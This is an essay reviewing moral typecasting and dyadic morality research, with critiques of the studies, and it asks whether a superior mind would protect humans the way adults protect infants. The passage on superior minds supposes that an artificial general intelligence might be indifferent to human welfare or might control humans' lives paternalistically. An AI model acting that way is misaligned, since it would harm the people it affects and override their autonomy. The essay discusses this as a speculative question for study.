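# Moral typecasting: are weaker minds seen as patients who deserve protection?

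## What does it mean to see someone as a moral agent or a moral patient?

Moral typecasting is the hypothesis in social psychology that the more people see someone as a moral agent, who does good or harm, the less they see that person as a moral patient, who receives it, and vice versa. Gray and Wegner (2009) named the hypothesis in *Moral Typecasting*. If people see infants and animals as poor agents and therefore as easily hurt, then a lack of ability may attract care as well as contempt. This bears on the more speculative question of how a mind far more capable than any human would see human beings.

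A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and so earn praise or blame, and a moral patient is a being to whom others can do right or wrong. In a theft, the thief is the agent and the victim is the patient. Gray and Wegner point out that theft requires both, because without a thief the missing object is merely lost, and without a victim whom the taking harms, the taker has merely acquired something. A patient has to be something that others can hurt or help, which is why shooting at a kitten differs from shooting at a tin can, even though the shooter does the same thing. Most adults can fill either role, since a thief can also be robbed. Both roles also come in degrees. People hold an adult more responsible than a child for the same damage, and they tend to think the child more vulnerable. Researchers usually measure patiency, the degree to which people see a being as a moral patient,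 by asking participants to rate how much pain the being feels.

Some beings seem to be only agents or only patients. A five-month-old who pulls out a fistful of someone's hair has done nothing wrong, but an adult who did the same to the infant would have. A family dog is similar, though people do scold dogs. A robot that finds its own way around a building may seem like the opposite, capable but impossible to hurt.

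These reactions depend on what people think is going on inside the infant, the dog or the robot. Psychologists study this as mind perception, meaning the mental capacities that an observer ascribes to another being, whether or not it has them. Agency is the perceived capacity to think, plan and control oneself. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel, for example pain, pleasure, hunger and fear. (The word has nothing to do with practice or seniority here. A newborn can have plenty of it.)

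### A survey of thirteen minds

The pairing of agency and experience comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a study published in *Science*. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people rank minds on one scale, from less mind to more, or on several. They collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people through a website. Participants read short descriptions of 13 characters: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling.

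Each survey covered a single question. People who chose the pain survey saw the characters two at a time, in all 78 possible pairs, and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Seventeen other surveys covered other mental capacities, such as hunger, planning and memory, in the same way. In six more, respondents made personal judgments, such as which character they liked more.

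The researchers then averaged the answers to get one score per capacity for each character, and looked at which capacities ranked the characters alike. For instance, characters with high scores for hunger tended to have high scores for fear. Factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of underlying scales that can reproduce such a pattern, showed that two scales accounted for 97% of the variance. The researchers named one scale Experience, which covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, Agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

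Ordinary adults scored high on both scales, and the dead woman scored high on neither. The infant and the animals were seen as having Experience but little Agency, while God and the robot were seen as having Agency but little Experience, so God and the robot don't fit on a single scale from less mind to more.

Two of the personal judgments linked the scales to morality. One survey asked respondents to imagine that they had to harm one of the two characters, and "which one would it be more painful for you to harm?" The average answers correlated at 0.85 with Experience (perceived feeling) and only 0.26 with Agency (perceived self-control). Another survey asked which character would deserve more punishment for causing a person's death, and those averages correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. In *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a Harvard University news item about the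 study, Kurt Gray applied these results to medicine and law. He said that people who see feelings in a vegetative patient will think it wrong to withdraw life support, and that the insanity defense reflects a habit of checking how much agency a wrongdoer had.

The other four judgments each correlated with both scales, at values between 0.38 and 0.72: liking a character, wanting to make it happy, thinking it has a soul and wanting to save it from destruction. The question about destruction asked whom to save when only one could survive, and respondents tended to choose the character with more mind of either kind.

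### What averages can and cannot show

The 97% figure describes differences among average ratings. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between respondents before the analysis, so the figure doesn't show that they nearly all agreed. The fetus and the vegetative patient, for example, landed near the middle of the Experience scale, which could mean that most people grant them a middling capacity to feel, or that some people grant them a great deal and others none. When researchers analyze the ratings of individuals, two factors explain much less of the variance. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports that factors much like Experience and Agency explained 43% and 19% of the variance in ratings that participants gave after a game. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, the two factors together explained 57.8%.

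After rotation, Experience and Agency each explain about 48% of the variance. Gray and colleagues report 88% for Experience and 8% for Agency, but those figures describe the factors before rotation, so they don't mean that feeling matters eleven times as much as thinking. With 18 capacities there are 18 units of variance to explain. The larger factor covered 15.85 of them (its eigenvalue), which is 88%, and the smaller covered 1.46. The researchers then rotated the two axes so that each capacity would lie close to one axis and far from the other, which changes how the variance is divided between the factors but not the total. The 48% figures come from squaring and adding up the loadings, which are the correlations between each capacity and each rotated factor. The loadings appear in the supplement, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*.

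The 88% is the share of variance explained by a general scale of having more or less mind. Gray and Wegner noted in 2009 that turning the rotated axes by 45 degrees produces this scale and a second one that contrasts Experience with Agency. A capacity with loadings *e* on Experience and *a* on Agency has a loading of (*e* + *a*)/√2 on the general scale and (*e* − *a*)/√2 on the contrast. Hunger's loadings change from 0.97 and 0.15 to 0.79 on the general scale and 0.58 on the contrast, and self-control's change from 0.18 and 0.97 to 0.81 and −0.56. Across all 18 capacities, the general scale explains about 88% of the variance and the contrast about 8%.

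Moral typecasting is a claim about the contrast, so among these 13 characters the effect would have to be detectable despite a much larger tendency to see thought and feeling in the same beings. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) went further in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, arguing that there is only one dimension. Their student participants rated about 40 entities, from a rock and a chair to a gorilla and the United Nations, and a single component explained between 80% and 85% of the variance in each of four studies. The choice of entities may partly explain this, because the more rocks and chairs a list contains, the more the difference between having a mind and having none will outweigh other differences. The four studies also covered only 11 capacities between them. Still, their result and the 88% both suggest that people tend to see thought and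 feeling in the same beings.

It is also unclear which capacities belong in each factor. Consciousness loaded almost equally on Experience (0.71) and Agency (0.69). Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objected to several items that loaded on both factors like this, and to the mix of planning, morality and memory within Agency. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, raised a deeper problem. In the original design, one person ranked the characters for pain and another ranked them for planning, so the results show how people compare beings but give little evidence about which capacities they think belong together. The comparison itself held up well when Weisman and colleagues repeated the survey with 248 people and found nearly the same two factors.

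They then reversed the design by having each participant rate one or two characters, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. The capacities fell into three groups, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. Telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint were grouped with guilt and pride under heart, while remembering things and working toward a goal were grouped with seeing and hearing under mind. Malle used a wider set of capacities and also found three groups, with the old Agency factor again split between moral capacities and perceiving, knowing and remembering. A low Agency score in the 2007 survey could therefore reflect a weak intellect, a weak conscience or both, which makes it harder to tell from that survey how people regard the unintelligent.

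The correlations with harm and punishment are based on only 13 characters. If these were a random sample of beings, the correlation of 0.26 between Agency and reluctance to harm would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The correlation for Experience was 0.85, and the difference was statistically significant, so Experience does seem to matter more for reluctance to harm, but we can't conclude from the survey that Agency is irrelevant. The respondents were also 78% white and 70% Christian, though *The Minds of God(s) and Humans* found broadly similar dimensions in Fiji and North America, except that agency split in two among Fijians, into a part concerned with oneself and a part concerned with others.

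### The worry about a superior mind

People have often mistreated those they saw as having lesser minds. Psychologists call it dehumanization when people see others as less than fully human, often by denying them some mental capacity. Weisman and colleagues observe that people have used such denials to justify oppression throughout history. Tzelios and colleagues cite research that connects denying mind to others with support for genocide and prejudice against sexual minorities. How much mind people see in an animal also affects whether they eat it.

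A superior mind is a hypothetical mind, artificial or not, whose abilities far exceed a human adult's. The difference between a physicist and a five-year-old might look trivial to it. If it judged others as people have often judged those they thought stupid, it would judge all humans that way. Steven Byrnes (2026) raises a version of this worry in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. Byrnes considers building such a system with something like human sympathy and fears that its sympathy might not extend to humans, in which case it could be as indifferent to human welfare as most people are to the welfare of bacteria.

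Some philosophers would answer that a superior mind would be mistaken to give humans lower moral standing. Moral standing is the degree to which a being's interests are thought to deserve protection for its own sake, and it need not keep rising with ability. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that nobody gives more productive or more rational people a greater claim to moral consideration. There may be a threshold above which everyone counts equally, in which case superhumans would have the same standing as humans. Schwitzgebel does not think this settles the matter, since a large enough difference in degree might become a difference in kind. Even if the threshold view is correct, the worry remains, because it concerns what a superior mind would in fact think and do. Such a mind could believe in a threshold and still set it too high for humans to meet.

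The 2007 survey offers some support for the worry. Respondents who could save only one of two characters tended to choose the one with more mind, and a human paired with a superior mind would have less.

### A reply in five steps

Bacteria make a poor comparison, however. People presumably disregard them because they see no feeling there, and an infant, who is hopeless at planning, gets no such treatment. The reply from moral typecasting builds on this difference. Humans might look to a superior mind the way infants look to adults, as beings who cannot do much but can certainly suffer. Spelled out, the argument needs five claims:

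1. Observers see beings with less agency as more able to suffer.
2. They do so when a being lacks intelligence, and not only when it lacks moral responsibility.
3. They treat a being better when they see it as able to suffer.
4. The protection they give covers what humans care about.
5. A superior mind would perceive others as people do.

The reply needs all of these claims to be true, and each could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gave each claim a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, would have to give the whole argument a probability of about one in three.

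The 2007 survey shows that agency and experience are separable, since an infant can have experience without much agency. It does not show that less of one brings more of the other, so it does not establish even the opening claim. The large general scale suggests that an observer who sees little thought in a being may see little feeling there too. Testing for a trade-off requires experiments that vary one quality and measure the other, which Gray and Wegner ran in 2009. They explain the trade-off by proposing that people see those involved in a moral situation in opposed roles. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) developed this idea into dyadic morality, the theory that people understand moral acts through a template of two minds, an intentional agent and a suffering patient.

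Even if the trade-off is real, it might depend on blame rather than intelligence. Infants lack both intelligence and moral responsibility, so people's protectiveness toward them doesn't show which of the two matters. Compared with a superior mind, adult humans would lack only general agency, which is power, competence or influence with no moral content. They could still lie, steal and start wars, and a superior mind might hold them fully responsible. If people feel protective toward infants because infants are innocent, the comparison gives no reason to expect a superior mind to protect adults.

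People can recognize that something suffers without doing anything about it. Many people, for example, believe that pigs feel pain but still eat bacon. The survey asked how painful respondents would find it to harm a character if they had to harm one of two, which measures discomfort in an imagined case.

Good treatment may also be the wrong kind. A well-loved dog gets food, shelter and a vet, but it doesn't decide where it lives or whether it has puppies. Humans want to run their own lives as well as avoid pain. An observer who thinks of them mainly as creatures that can be hurt might carefully protect their comfort but give them no say in anything else.

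Every respondent in these studies was human. A superior mind might have no tendency to sort others into agents and patients, or might draw the boundary elsewhere. Byrnes suspects that human sympathy starts from inborn detectors for faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch, which reliably respond to family members but not to bacteria. A mind built differently would lack these detectors unless someone added them. Even people vary in how they see cases between family members and bacteria. Byrnes gives the example of someone who regards bees as little automatons until a blog post, or a change of heart among friends, makes them seem worth caring about, though the change can also go the other way.

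## Why would people sort others into those who act and those who suffer?

The 2007 survey found that people tend to see thought and feeling in the same beings, so proponents of moral typecasting have to explain why people making moral judgments would see less of one where they see more of the other. Their explanation is dyadic morality. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people recognize wrongdoing by comparing events with a template of an intentional agent and a suffering patient.

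A template in this sense is a rough picture of the typical case, which people build up from examples. Most people picture a dog as an animal that has fur and a tail and barks. A hairless Chihuahua is still a dog, but a less typical one. On this view, the typical wrong is one person deliberately hurting another. Gray and colleagues describe a test in which about 100 people from various cultures each named a morally wrong act. Just over half (51%) named killing, rape or some other deliberate injury, 19% named stealing and 10% named cheating or lying. So harm seems to come to mind first. The theory's stronger claim is that people also judge less typical wrongs, such as gossip and nepotism, by their resemblance to deliberate injury.

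Schein and Gray (2018) revised the theory in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, where they illustrate the stronger claim with an invented verb. When people read that a man "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried," they assume that he did something wrong, even though they don't know what gishing is, only that he did it on purpose and the girl cried.

### Why the roles are separate

Nobody can steal $20 from their own wallet, so the thief and the victim have to be different people. Gray and colleagues compare this with dominance, which also takes two people in different roles. If Ann dominates Bob, Bob doesn't dominate Ann. They argue that people assign the moral roles to different people even when the facts don't clearly separate them. After a suicide, for instance, people may see the bereaved family as the victims, or look for a culprit who drove the person to it. When the press covered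 a father's consensual sexual relationship with his adult daughter, observers could still see him as the agent and her as the patient.

But the comparison with dominance goes further than the wallet example supports. The example shows only that one person can't fill both roles in a single act. Two neighbors who steal from each other in the same afternoon each fill both.

The template could be exactly as the theory describes even if people forgot everyone's role as soon as an act was over. Typecasting therefore needs an extra step, in which people continue to see someone in the role they played in one act. Gray and colleagues illustrate this with Leonard Nimoy, who played the unemotional Spock in *Star Trek*. Audiences assumed that Nimoy was as rational as the character and had trouble accepting him in other parts. Similarly, someone who rescues people might come to seem generally capable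 and hard to hurt, while a victim might come to seem generally sensitive and blameless. Gray and Wegner's 2009 experiments looked for this pattern.

### Finding a victim for a burnt flag

If people understand wrongs through a template with two places, they should tend to fill an empty place. Gray and colleagues call this dyadic completion and compare it to an optical illusion in which people looking at three discs with missing wedges see a triangle that isn't there.

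If a man burns his own flag alone in his yard, nobody gets hurt. An observer who thinks this is wrong can see an agent and an intention but no obvious patient. According to the theory, the observer will sense a victim anyway, perhaps the country or the soldiers who died for the flag, and will see more suffering the more wrong the act seems.

Gray and colleagues describe a study in which Gray and Ward looked for this link. Participants read about someone burning a flag. Some then rated how painful two injuries would be, a cut finger and a stubbed toe, and others rated how gross two foods were, a glass of vinegar and a tin of sardines. Participants who judged the flag burning more immoral also rated the injuries as more painful. The food ratings showed no such link, which suggests that the flag burning didn't simply put people in a mood to rate everything as worse.

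Political differences could also explain this result. Gray and colleagues cite evidence that conservatives see more capacity for feeling in other people than liberals do, and conservatives presumably object more to flag burning. Conservatives could therefore give higher ratings to both the injuries and the act without inferring anything about one from the other.

A reaction-time study partly supports the theory. Participants responded faster to "harmful" after seeing "unfair," "disloyal" or "impure" than to those words after seeing "harmful." This suggests that other kinds of wrong bring harm to mind, but it doesn't show that people picture a particular victim.

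Completion should also work in the other direction, so people who see suffering should look for someone to blame. In medieval France, a court tried and hanged a pig found next to a dead child. People also blame gods, spirits and witches for illness and failed harvests. Gray and colleagues note that US states with worse health have a larger share of people who strongly believe in God. Differences in income or education might explain this, though.

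The best evidence that intention and suffering are linked comes from an experiment in which electric shocks of the same voltage hurt more when another person gave them on purpose than when they came by accident. However, the participants felt real shocks, while an observer who thinks flag burning has a victim has to imagine the whole injury.

### From suffering to perceived harm

Schein and Gray concede that the claims made in 2012 went beyond the evidence at the time. Their main change was to define harm as whatever an observer intuitively perceives as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient. The earlier version already allowed the suffering to exist only in the observer's perception, but did not make this part of the definition. Schein and Gray also treat harm as a matter of degree, and expect people to condemn an act more when they perceive more harm in it, from overspending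 and speeding to theft and murder.

Schein and Gray also made explicit that perceived harm works together with a broken norm and bad feeling in moral judgment. Giving a stranger a million dollars is unexpected, but it doesn't upset anyone. An adult who spits in a bowl of soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners, but the act doesn't seem wrong in the way a moral violation does. They think this is because it lacks harm. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) later refined the account of feeling in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* by separating gut arousal from the judgment that something is, for example, disgusting.

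Seeing an act as harmful can also make people think it is wrong, and thinking it is wrong can make it seem more harmful, so people who keep discussing it may condemn it more and more strongly. Schein and Gray call this the dyadic loop. One of their examples is Dr. Kellogg, known for breakfast cereal, who in 1890 quoted the view that masturbation had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox.

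The 2018 definition also broadens what counts as a patient, from a mind that suffers, as in the 2012 version, to anything an observer thinks vulnerable, including future generations and the environment. A coral reef, for example, is easy to damage but presumably feels nothing. A person could therefore count as a patient by seeming easy to damage, without seeming especially sensitive to pain, the trait typecasting researchers usually measure.

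### Who seems easiest to victimize

Even if everyone condemns harm, people could still disagree about right and wrong because they see different victims. Gray and Kubin, in *Victimhood*, suggest that liberals and conservatives often do. Womick, Kubin, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in the 12 studies of *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. They asked about assumptions of vulnerability, which are people's beliefs about who or what is especially susceptible to harm, mistreatment and victimization. More than 6,000 people took part, according to a University at Buffalo news item, *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026).

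*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 932 participants rated the vulnerability of targets in four groups: the environment, marginalized people such as immigrants, powerful people such as police officers, and the divine. Participants also judged scenarios in which someone victimized these targets. Liberals gave higher vulnerability ratings than conservatives to the environment and marginalized people, and conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The researchers found the same pattern among 1,832 religious Americans and among 403 people who saw only abstract definitions of the groups.

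The ratings also predicted which charities people chose to support. When 186 participants chose between pairs of real charities, knowing that the researchers would donate according to their choices, they favored charities for the groups they thought vulnerable. In another study, 920 people gave much the same ratings a week apart.

The far left and the far right ranked groups in roughly the same order of vulnerability, and both rated immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. They differed in how far apart they placed the groups. Womick and colleagues conclude that liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable victims and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more evenly spread among individuals. Manne overstates this difference by reporting that conservatives see all the groups as equally vulnerable.

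The shared order fits the idea that power makes someone seem harder to hurt, but being vulnerable to mistreatment is different from being sensitive to pain. Someone might think a punch would hurt a CEO just as much as an immigrant, and still think the immigrant is far more likely to be punched. The studies are also about social power, so they give no direct evidence about how unintelligent people are seen.

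The liberal pattern looks a lot like typecasting, much more than the conservative pattern does. A template that everyone shares doesn't by itself explain this difference, which suggests that how sharply people sort others into victims and oppressors depends partly on their beliefs about society. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues note in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* that all the participants in the earlier version of this work were in the United States. The pattern may therefore reflect American politics in particular.

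One of the studies was an experiment on blame in which, as Dolan describes it, 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Some first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm, some wrote about how the homeless person might be, and a control group only read the story. Those who wrote about the executive judged the refusal less immoral, and those who wrote about the homeless person judged it more immoral.

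Dyadic morality predicts the harsher judgment, since a more vulnerable victim means more harm. Typecasting predicts the milder one, because the executive is the agent in this story and thinking of an agent as a patient should reduce blame. But the milder judgment also has a simpler explanation. People who have just listed an executive's troubles may have thought of excuses, such as debts or a fear of being robbed, and these would reduce blame whether or not people sort others into agents and patients.

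### Objections and replies

In *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, the philosopher Adam Arico (2012) argues that the dyadic definition is far too narrow to capture all of morality, or even all of moral psychology. Breaking a promise to someone who has died might be a case it misses, because doing so seems wrong even though the dead person can't suffer from it.

Gray and Schein (2012), whose *Two Minds Vs. Two Philosophies* appeared in the same journal issue, answer this kind of objection by pointing out that concepts have fuzzy edges. Penguins, for example, don't refute the idea that people picture a bird as something that flies. That is a good answer if the claim is that most wrongs fit the template. But Gray and Schein also write that people perceive a blameworthy agent and a suffering victim in *all* instances of immorality, and a single clear exception would count against that. *Moral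 Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* similarly objects that the theory's proponents appeal to flexible categories while treating an agent and a patient as necessary and sufficient conditions.

The most famous possible exception is a story about a brother and sister who have sex, use protection and enjoy it. People still call this wrong when they can no longer point to any harm, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt called moral dumbfounding. Gray and colleagues reply that someone on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can know it is safe and still be terrified of the height. People might likewise still sense harm after agreeing there is none. This is plausible, but it means a participant's sincere denial of harm no longer counts as evidence against the theory. Its proponents then need another measure of perceived harm, such as reaction times, and have to accept the result if it shows none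 either.

Other critics think that morality has several sources. Haidt and Jesse Graham's moral foundations theory holds that people have separate concerns with harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Schein and Gray reply that these categories are like genres of music, useful for sorting values but not evidence of separate mechanisms in the mind. Womick and colleagues add that in data from moral foundations researchers, loyalty correlates at 0.88 with authority, while the loyalty questions have an average loading of only 0.54 on loyalty. This comparison is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because single questions are noisy and often have modest loadings even on a distinct factor. But the 0.88 correlation still makes it unlikely that loyalty and authority are independent concerns.

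In another study, 484 people gave their positions on eight political issues. For issues about the environment and marginalized groups, their assumptions about vulnerability predicted those positions much better than moral foundations did. This supports harm as an explanation of political disagreement, but it doesn't rule out other concerns, since beliefs about who is vulnerable might follow from loyalty to a political side.

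*Psychological Inquiry* published the 2012 article with commentaries. Several commentators were sympathetic to the idea but not to the word "essence." Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) wrote that the theory "provocatively but productively" oversimplifies the role of consequences. In *Cubist Consequentialism*, Bauman, Wisneski and Skitka (2012) called mind perception a vital component of moral judgment. They wrote that the agent-patient pair helps to organize processes that often operate, which is a much weaker claim than that these processes always operate.

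Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012), in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, found the theory compellingly simple. Pizarro and Tannenbaum had argued elsewhere that people judge character more than acts. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that people can rate beating a cat as worse than beating a wife, even though it does less harm, if it suggests a more evil character. They reply that judging character also means judging a mind, above all its intentions. This reply defends the importance of minds but partly concedes the point about harm, because condemnation in this case doesn't follow the amount of suffering.

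Gray, Waytz and Young answered the commentators in the same issue, and Gray and Schein draw on that answer to distinguish the form of moral thought from its content. On their account, disloyalty and dishonesty are different ways an agent can hurt a patient, so a long list of moral concerns is compatible with a single template. But the distinction can't show that the template exists, since a psychologist who believed in five separate mechanisms could accept the same list.

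Arico also objects to typecasting itself, arguing that Gray and Wegner's data fail to show that seeing someone as an agent excludes seeing the same person as a patient, or that either perception causes the other. The differences in ratings may come from other features of the characters. Suppose participants think a firefighter would feel less pain than an office worker. Their reason could be that the firefighter does more good, but people also imagine firefighters as fit and used to burns. Gray and colleagues point out that villains as well as heroes get lower pain ratings, so admiration alone can't explain the effect. Toughness still could, because people may expect both heroes and villains to be tough.

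### If the template theory is false

People could rate moral agents as less sensitive to pain without having a template of agent and patient in mind, simply because they assume agents are tougher. Common sense about self-protection would be enough to explain some other judgments. For example, people will conclude that an infant is in more danger than an adult in a burning house because only the adult can walk out. And if people find it hard to feel sorry for someone and angry at them at the same time, they will blame victims less.

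Each of these explanations accounts for only part of typecasting. Self-protection explains why the infant seems more at risk, but not why anyone would think a burn hurts an infant more. Sympathy explains why victims escape blame, but not why heroes would seem to feel less pain. If the template theory is false, the measured patterns remain, but there is less reason to think they have a single cause or will extend to new cases.

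If the cause is toughness, people should give low pain ratings to a boxer who has done nothing especially good or bad. If the cause is the moral template, the boxer's strength alone shouldn't affect the ratings, but they should change when a character does something good or evil and is otherwise the same.

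## Are beings with less agency seen as more able to suffer?

Whether toughness or a moral template is the better explanation matters only if people do see less feeling where they see more agency. For their 2009 experiments, Gray and Wegner gave short surveys to people in dining halls, shopping centers and train stations on and around an urban campus. They offered a candy bar to anyone whose survey took more than a minute.

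### A child, and a man with a disability

In the simplest survey, 69 people saw pictures of Sam and Roger, who were each either 5 or 25 years old. Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Participants rated Sam as less responsible, and his behavior as less intentional, when he was five than when he was an adult. They also rated Roger as feeling more pain when he was five than when he was an adult.

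The survey shows, unsurprisingly, that people see less agency and more feeling in a child, but it doesn't show that one perception leads to the other. Children have smaller legs and cry over cuts that adults shrug off, and an observer could infer from this that they feel more, without thinking about agency.

The design has another weakness, which is clearer in the description in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project (Klein et al., 2018). One group of participants read about an adult who hurt a child, and the other read about a child who hurt an adult. The child victim therefore always had an adult attacker, whose behavior seemed more intentional. Dyadic morality predicts that observers will see more suffering where they see more intention, so participants may have seen more pain in the child partly because an adult pushed the tray. Two more groups, with a child hurting a child and an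 adult hurting an adult, would have separated the effect of the victim's age from that of the attacker's.

A survey of 60 people removed age as a factor by describing only adult men. Half the participants read about Matthew, a man with a severe intellectual disability and the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, who could still learn complex tasks with enough training. The others read about Chris, a man in his twenties with many memories, "some happy and some sad," who was fairly satisfied with his life. In the story, each man then did two bad things on the orders of a mafia boss (killing a man and stealing a painting) and two good things on the orders of a police sergeant (defusing a bomb and rescuing hostages). The researchers included the orders to keep participants from giving everyone the highest possible rating for responsibility.

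On seven-point scales, Matthew averaged 4.25 for agency (responsibility and intention combined) and Chris averaged 5.54. For patiency, measured by agreement that the man "can experience pain" and "can experience pleasure," Matthew averaged 5.83 and Chris 4.28. Psychologists often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large. The reported averages and spreads give a *d* of about 1.1 for patiency and 1.0 for agency.

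The result was the same whether the acts were good or bad, and whether the feeling was pain or pleasure. Participants gave Matthew less credit for the rescue and less blame for the killing. This counts against the idea that they were just being kind to a disabled man, since kindness would have led them to give him more credit. If anything, the descriptions would have weakened the result, because only Chris's mentioned happy and sad memories.

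Chris's average score of 4.28 is puzzling, though, because it is barely above the midpoint of the scale, and nearly everyone should strongly agree that an ordinary man can feel pain and pleasure. Gray and Wegner describe the scale as running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," so they must have reversed the numbers for a high score to mean more feeling. Some participants may have misread the scale too. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* does give some support for the direction of the difference, as its participants saw a baby, a child and a person with a disability as having relatively little agency and more experience.

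This survey is the most directly relevant to a superior mind, because Matthew differs from Chris in intellect, not in age or size. But participants also held Matthew less responsible, so the survey can't show whether his intellect or his lower perceived responsibility made him seem more sensitive.

### Saints, killers and bare feet

The people in these surveys had either ordinary agency or less. To include people with more agency, Gray and Wegner asked 38 participants to imagine 14 people stepping barefoot on a piece of glass hidden in a carpet. Three were famous for doing good (Mother Teresa, the Dalai Lama and Martin Luther King Jr.) and three for doing evil (Osama bin Laden, Hitler and the serial killer Ted Bundy). Three were likely to seem like moral patients: an orphan, a victim of date rape and a man with Down syndrome. The other five included a radiology technician, a high school teacher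 and Britney Spears.

Participants rated how much pain each person would feel by circling one of a row of cartoon faces, a scale nurses use with children. They also rated what each person deserved for their actions in life, from extreme blame to extreme praise, with neither at the midpoint. Gray and Wegner measured moral agency as the distance from that midpoint, so Hitler and Mother Teresa could both score high.

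Across the 14 people, this measure correlated with perceived pain at −0.67, meaning that the more blame or praise someone deserved, the less the glass seemed to hurt. The correlation was −0.64 without the three villains and −0.66 without the three heroes, so it didn't depend on dislike of the villains or reverence for the heroes. Gray and Wegner also calculated the correlation separately for each participant and got similar results, so averaging across participants didn't create the pattern.

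With only 14 people to rate, the estimate is rough. Even if they were a random sample of people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.2. But Gray and Wegner chose extreme cases and left out people who are hard to place, such as a soldier who committed crimes and came home traumatized. They also don't report the correlation without the three patients, which would have shown more directly whether heroes and villains seem less sensitive than a radiology technician, or whether the orphan and the other patients seem more sensitive than everyone else.

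In a second version, participants guessed how long each of the 14 people could keep a hand in ice water. The correlation between moral agency and sensitivity to pain was even stronger, at −0.78. But this question is about endurance, which depends partly on self-control. The Dalai Lama might feel the cold as sharply as anyone and keep his hand in the water through self-discipline. Since psychologists count self-control as part of agency, this measure of patiency will correlate negatively with agency even if participants don't think that people with more agency feel less. The question about glass is better because it is only about how much the cut hurts.

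These results seem to conflict with the 2007 survey, in which people tended to see thought and feeling in the same beings. The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference. The survey's targets included a frog, a robot and a dead woman, which differ widely in how much mind people see in them. The 14 people with the glass were all human and differed much less, so a trade-off between thought and feeling was easier to detect.

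Research on artificial minds fits this explanation. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) asked participants to rate 14 AI systems and other entities. Those that seemed to have more experience also seemed more like moral patients. The same was true of agency, even with experience held constant, though that link was less than half as strong. Agency here meant the ability to think and plan, not a record of good or evil deeds, so the result doesn't contradict the survey about saints and killers. But it makes it very unlikely that, as a general rule, less agency means more patiency. The trade-off may appear only among beings that an observer already sees as having roughly the same amount of mind, which is how adults see themselves and children. A superior mind might not see itself and humans that way.

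### Michael, Jeffrey and the coffee

Heroes differ from orphans in many ways, so Gray and Wegner next made up two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed in only one respect. Participants answered each question on a scale from 1, "definitely Michael," to 7, "definitely Jeffrey," where 4 meant they couldn't decide.

In the description given to 78 participants, Michael's genes made him more sensitive to pain and Jeffrey's made him less sensitive. When both men got a massage, participants thought Michael enjoyed it more (average answer 3.19), although they had read only about the men's sensitivity to pain. When the two men then stole a car together, participants held Jeffrey slightly more responsible (average answer 4.41).

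Another 50 people read about a new chief executive who wanted to scrap a company's environmental policies. Jeffrey walked out of a meeting in protest, and Michael followed him. Participants thought Jeffrey deserved much more praise than Michael (6.28). They thought Michael felt more pain than Jeffrey when a restaurant accident spilled scalding coffee on both men (3.16).

In the version with bad deeds, 42 people read that Jeffrey led the push for polluting policies and fired an employee who objected, while Michael went along. They blamed Jeffrey more (5.24) and again thought Michael felt more pain from the coffee (3.64). Under the just-world hypothesis, people like to believe that everyone gets what they deserve, so Gray and Wegner point out that it predicts the opposite result, with the worse man seeming to suffer more.

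These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier surveys, because the researchers controlled the one thing that differed between the men. But that difference could affect more than moral agency. Jeffrey takes the lead in both office stories, and people may think that leaders are tough. Similarly, in the car theft, a man who hardly feels pain might seem bolder and so more likely to be the ringleader. Gray and Wegner tested this objection in two further studies and found that only the moral kind of agency went with lower patiency.

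The effects were also small. In the story about pollution, the average answer was 0.36 points from "can't decide" on a scale that allowed 3 points in either direction. The scale measured how sure people were about who felt more pain, not how large they thought the difference was, so someone could circle "definitely Michael" and still believe the difference was trivial. If the true effect were the size Gray and Wegner measured, a repeat with another 42 people would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

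A later experiment with bad deeds is consistent with this. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants judged a human or chatbot assistant that did something immoral or morally neutral. They ascribed less moral patiency to the immoral assistant, and the drop was larger for the human. This might be because people think wrongdoers deserve less concern, rather than because they think wrongdoers feel less. But that wouldn't explain why the man who stood up for the environment seemed to mind the coffee less.

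### Does the role stick?

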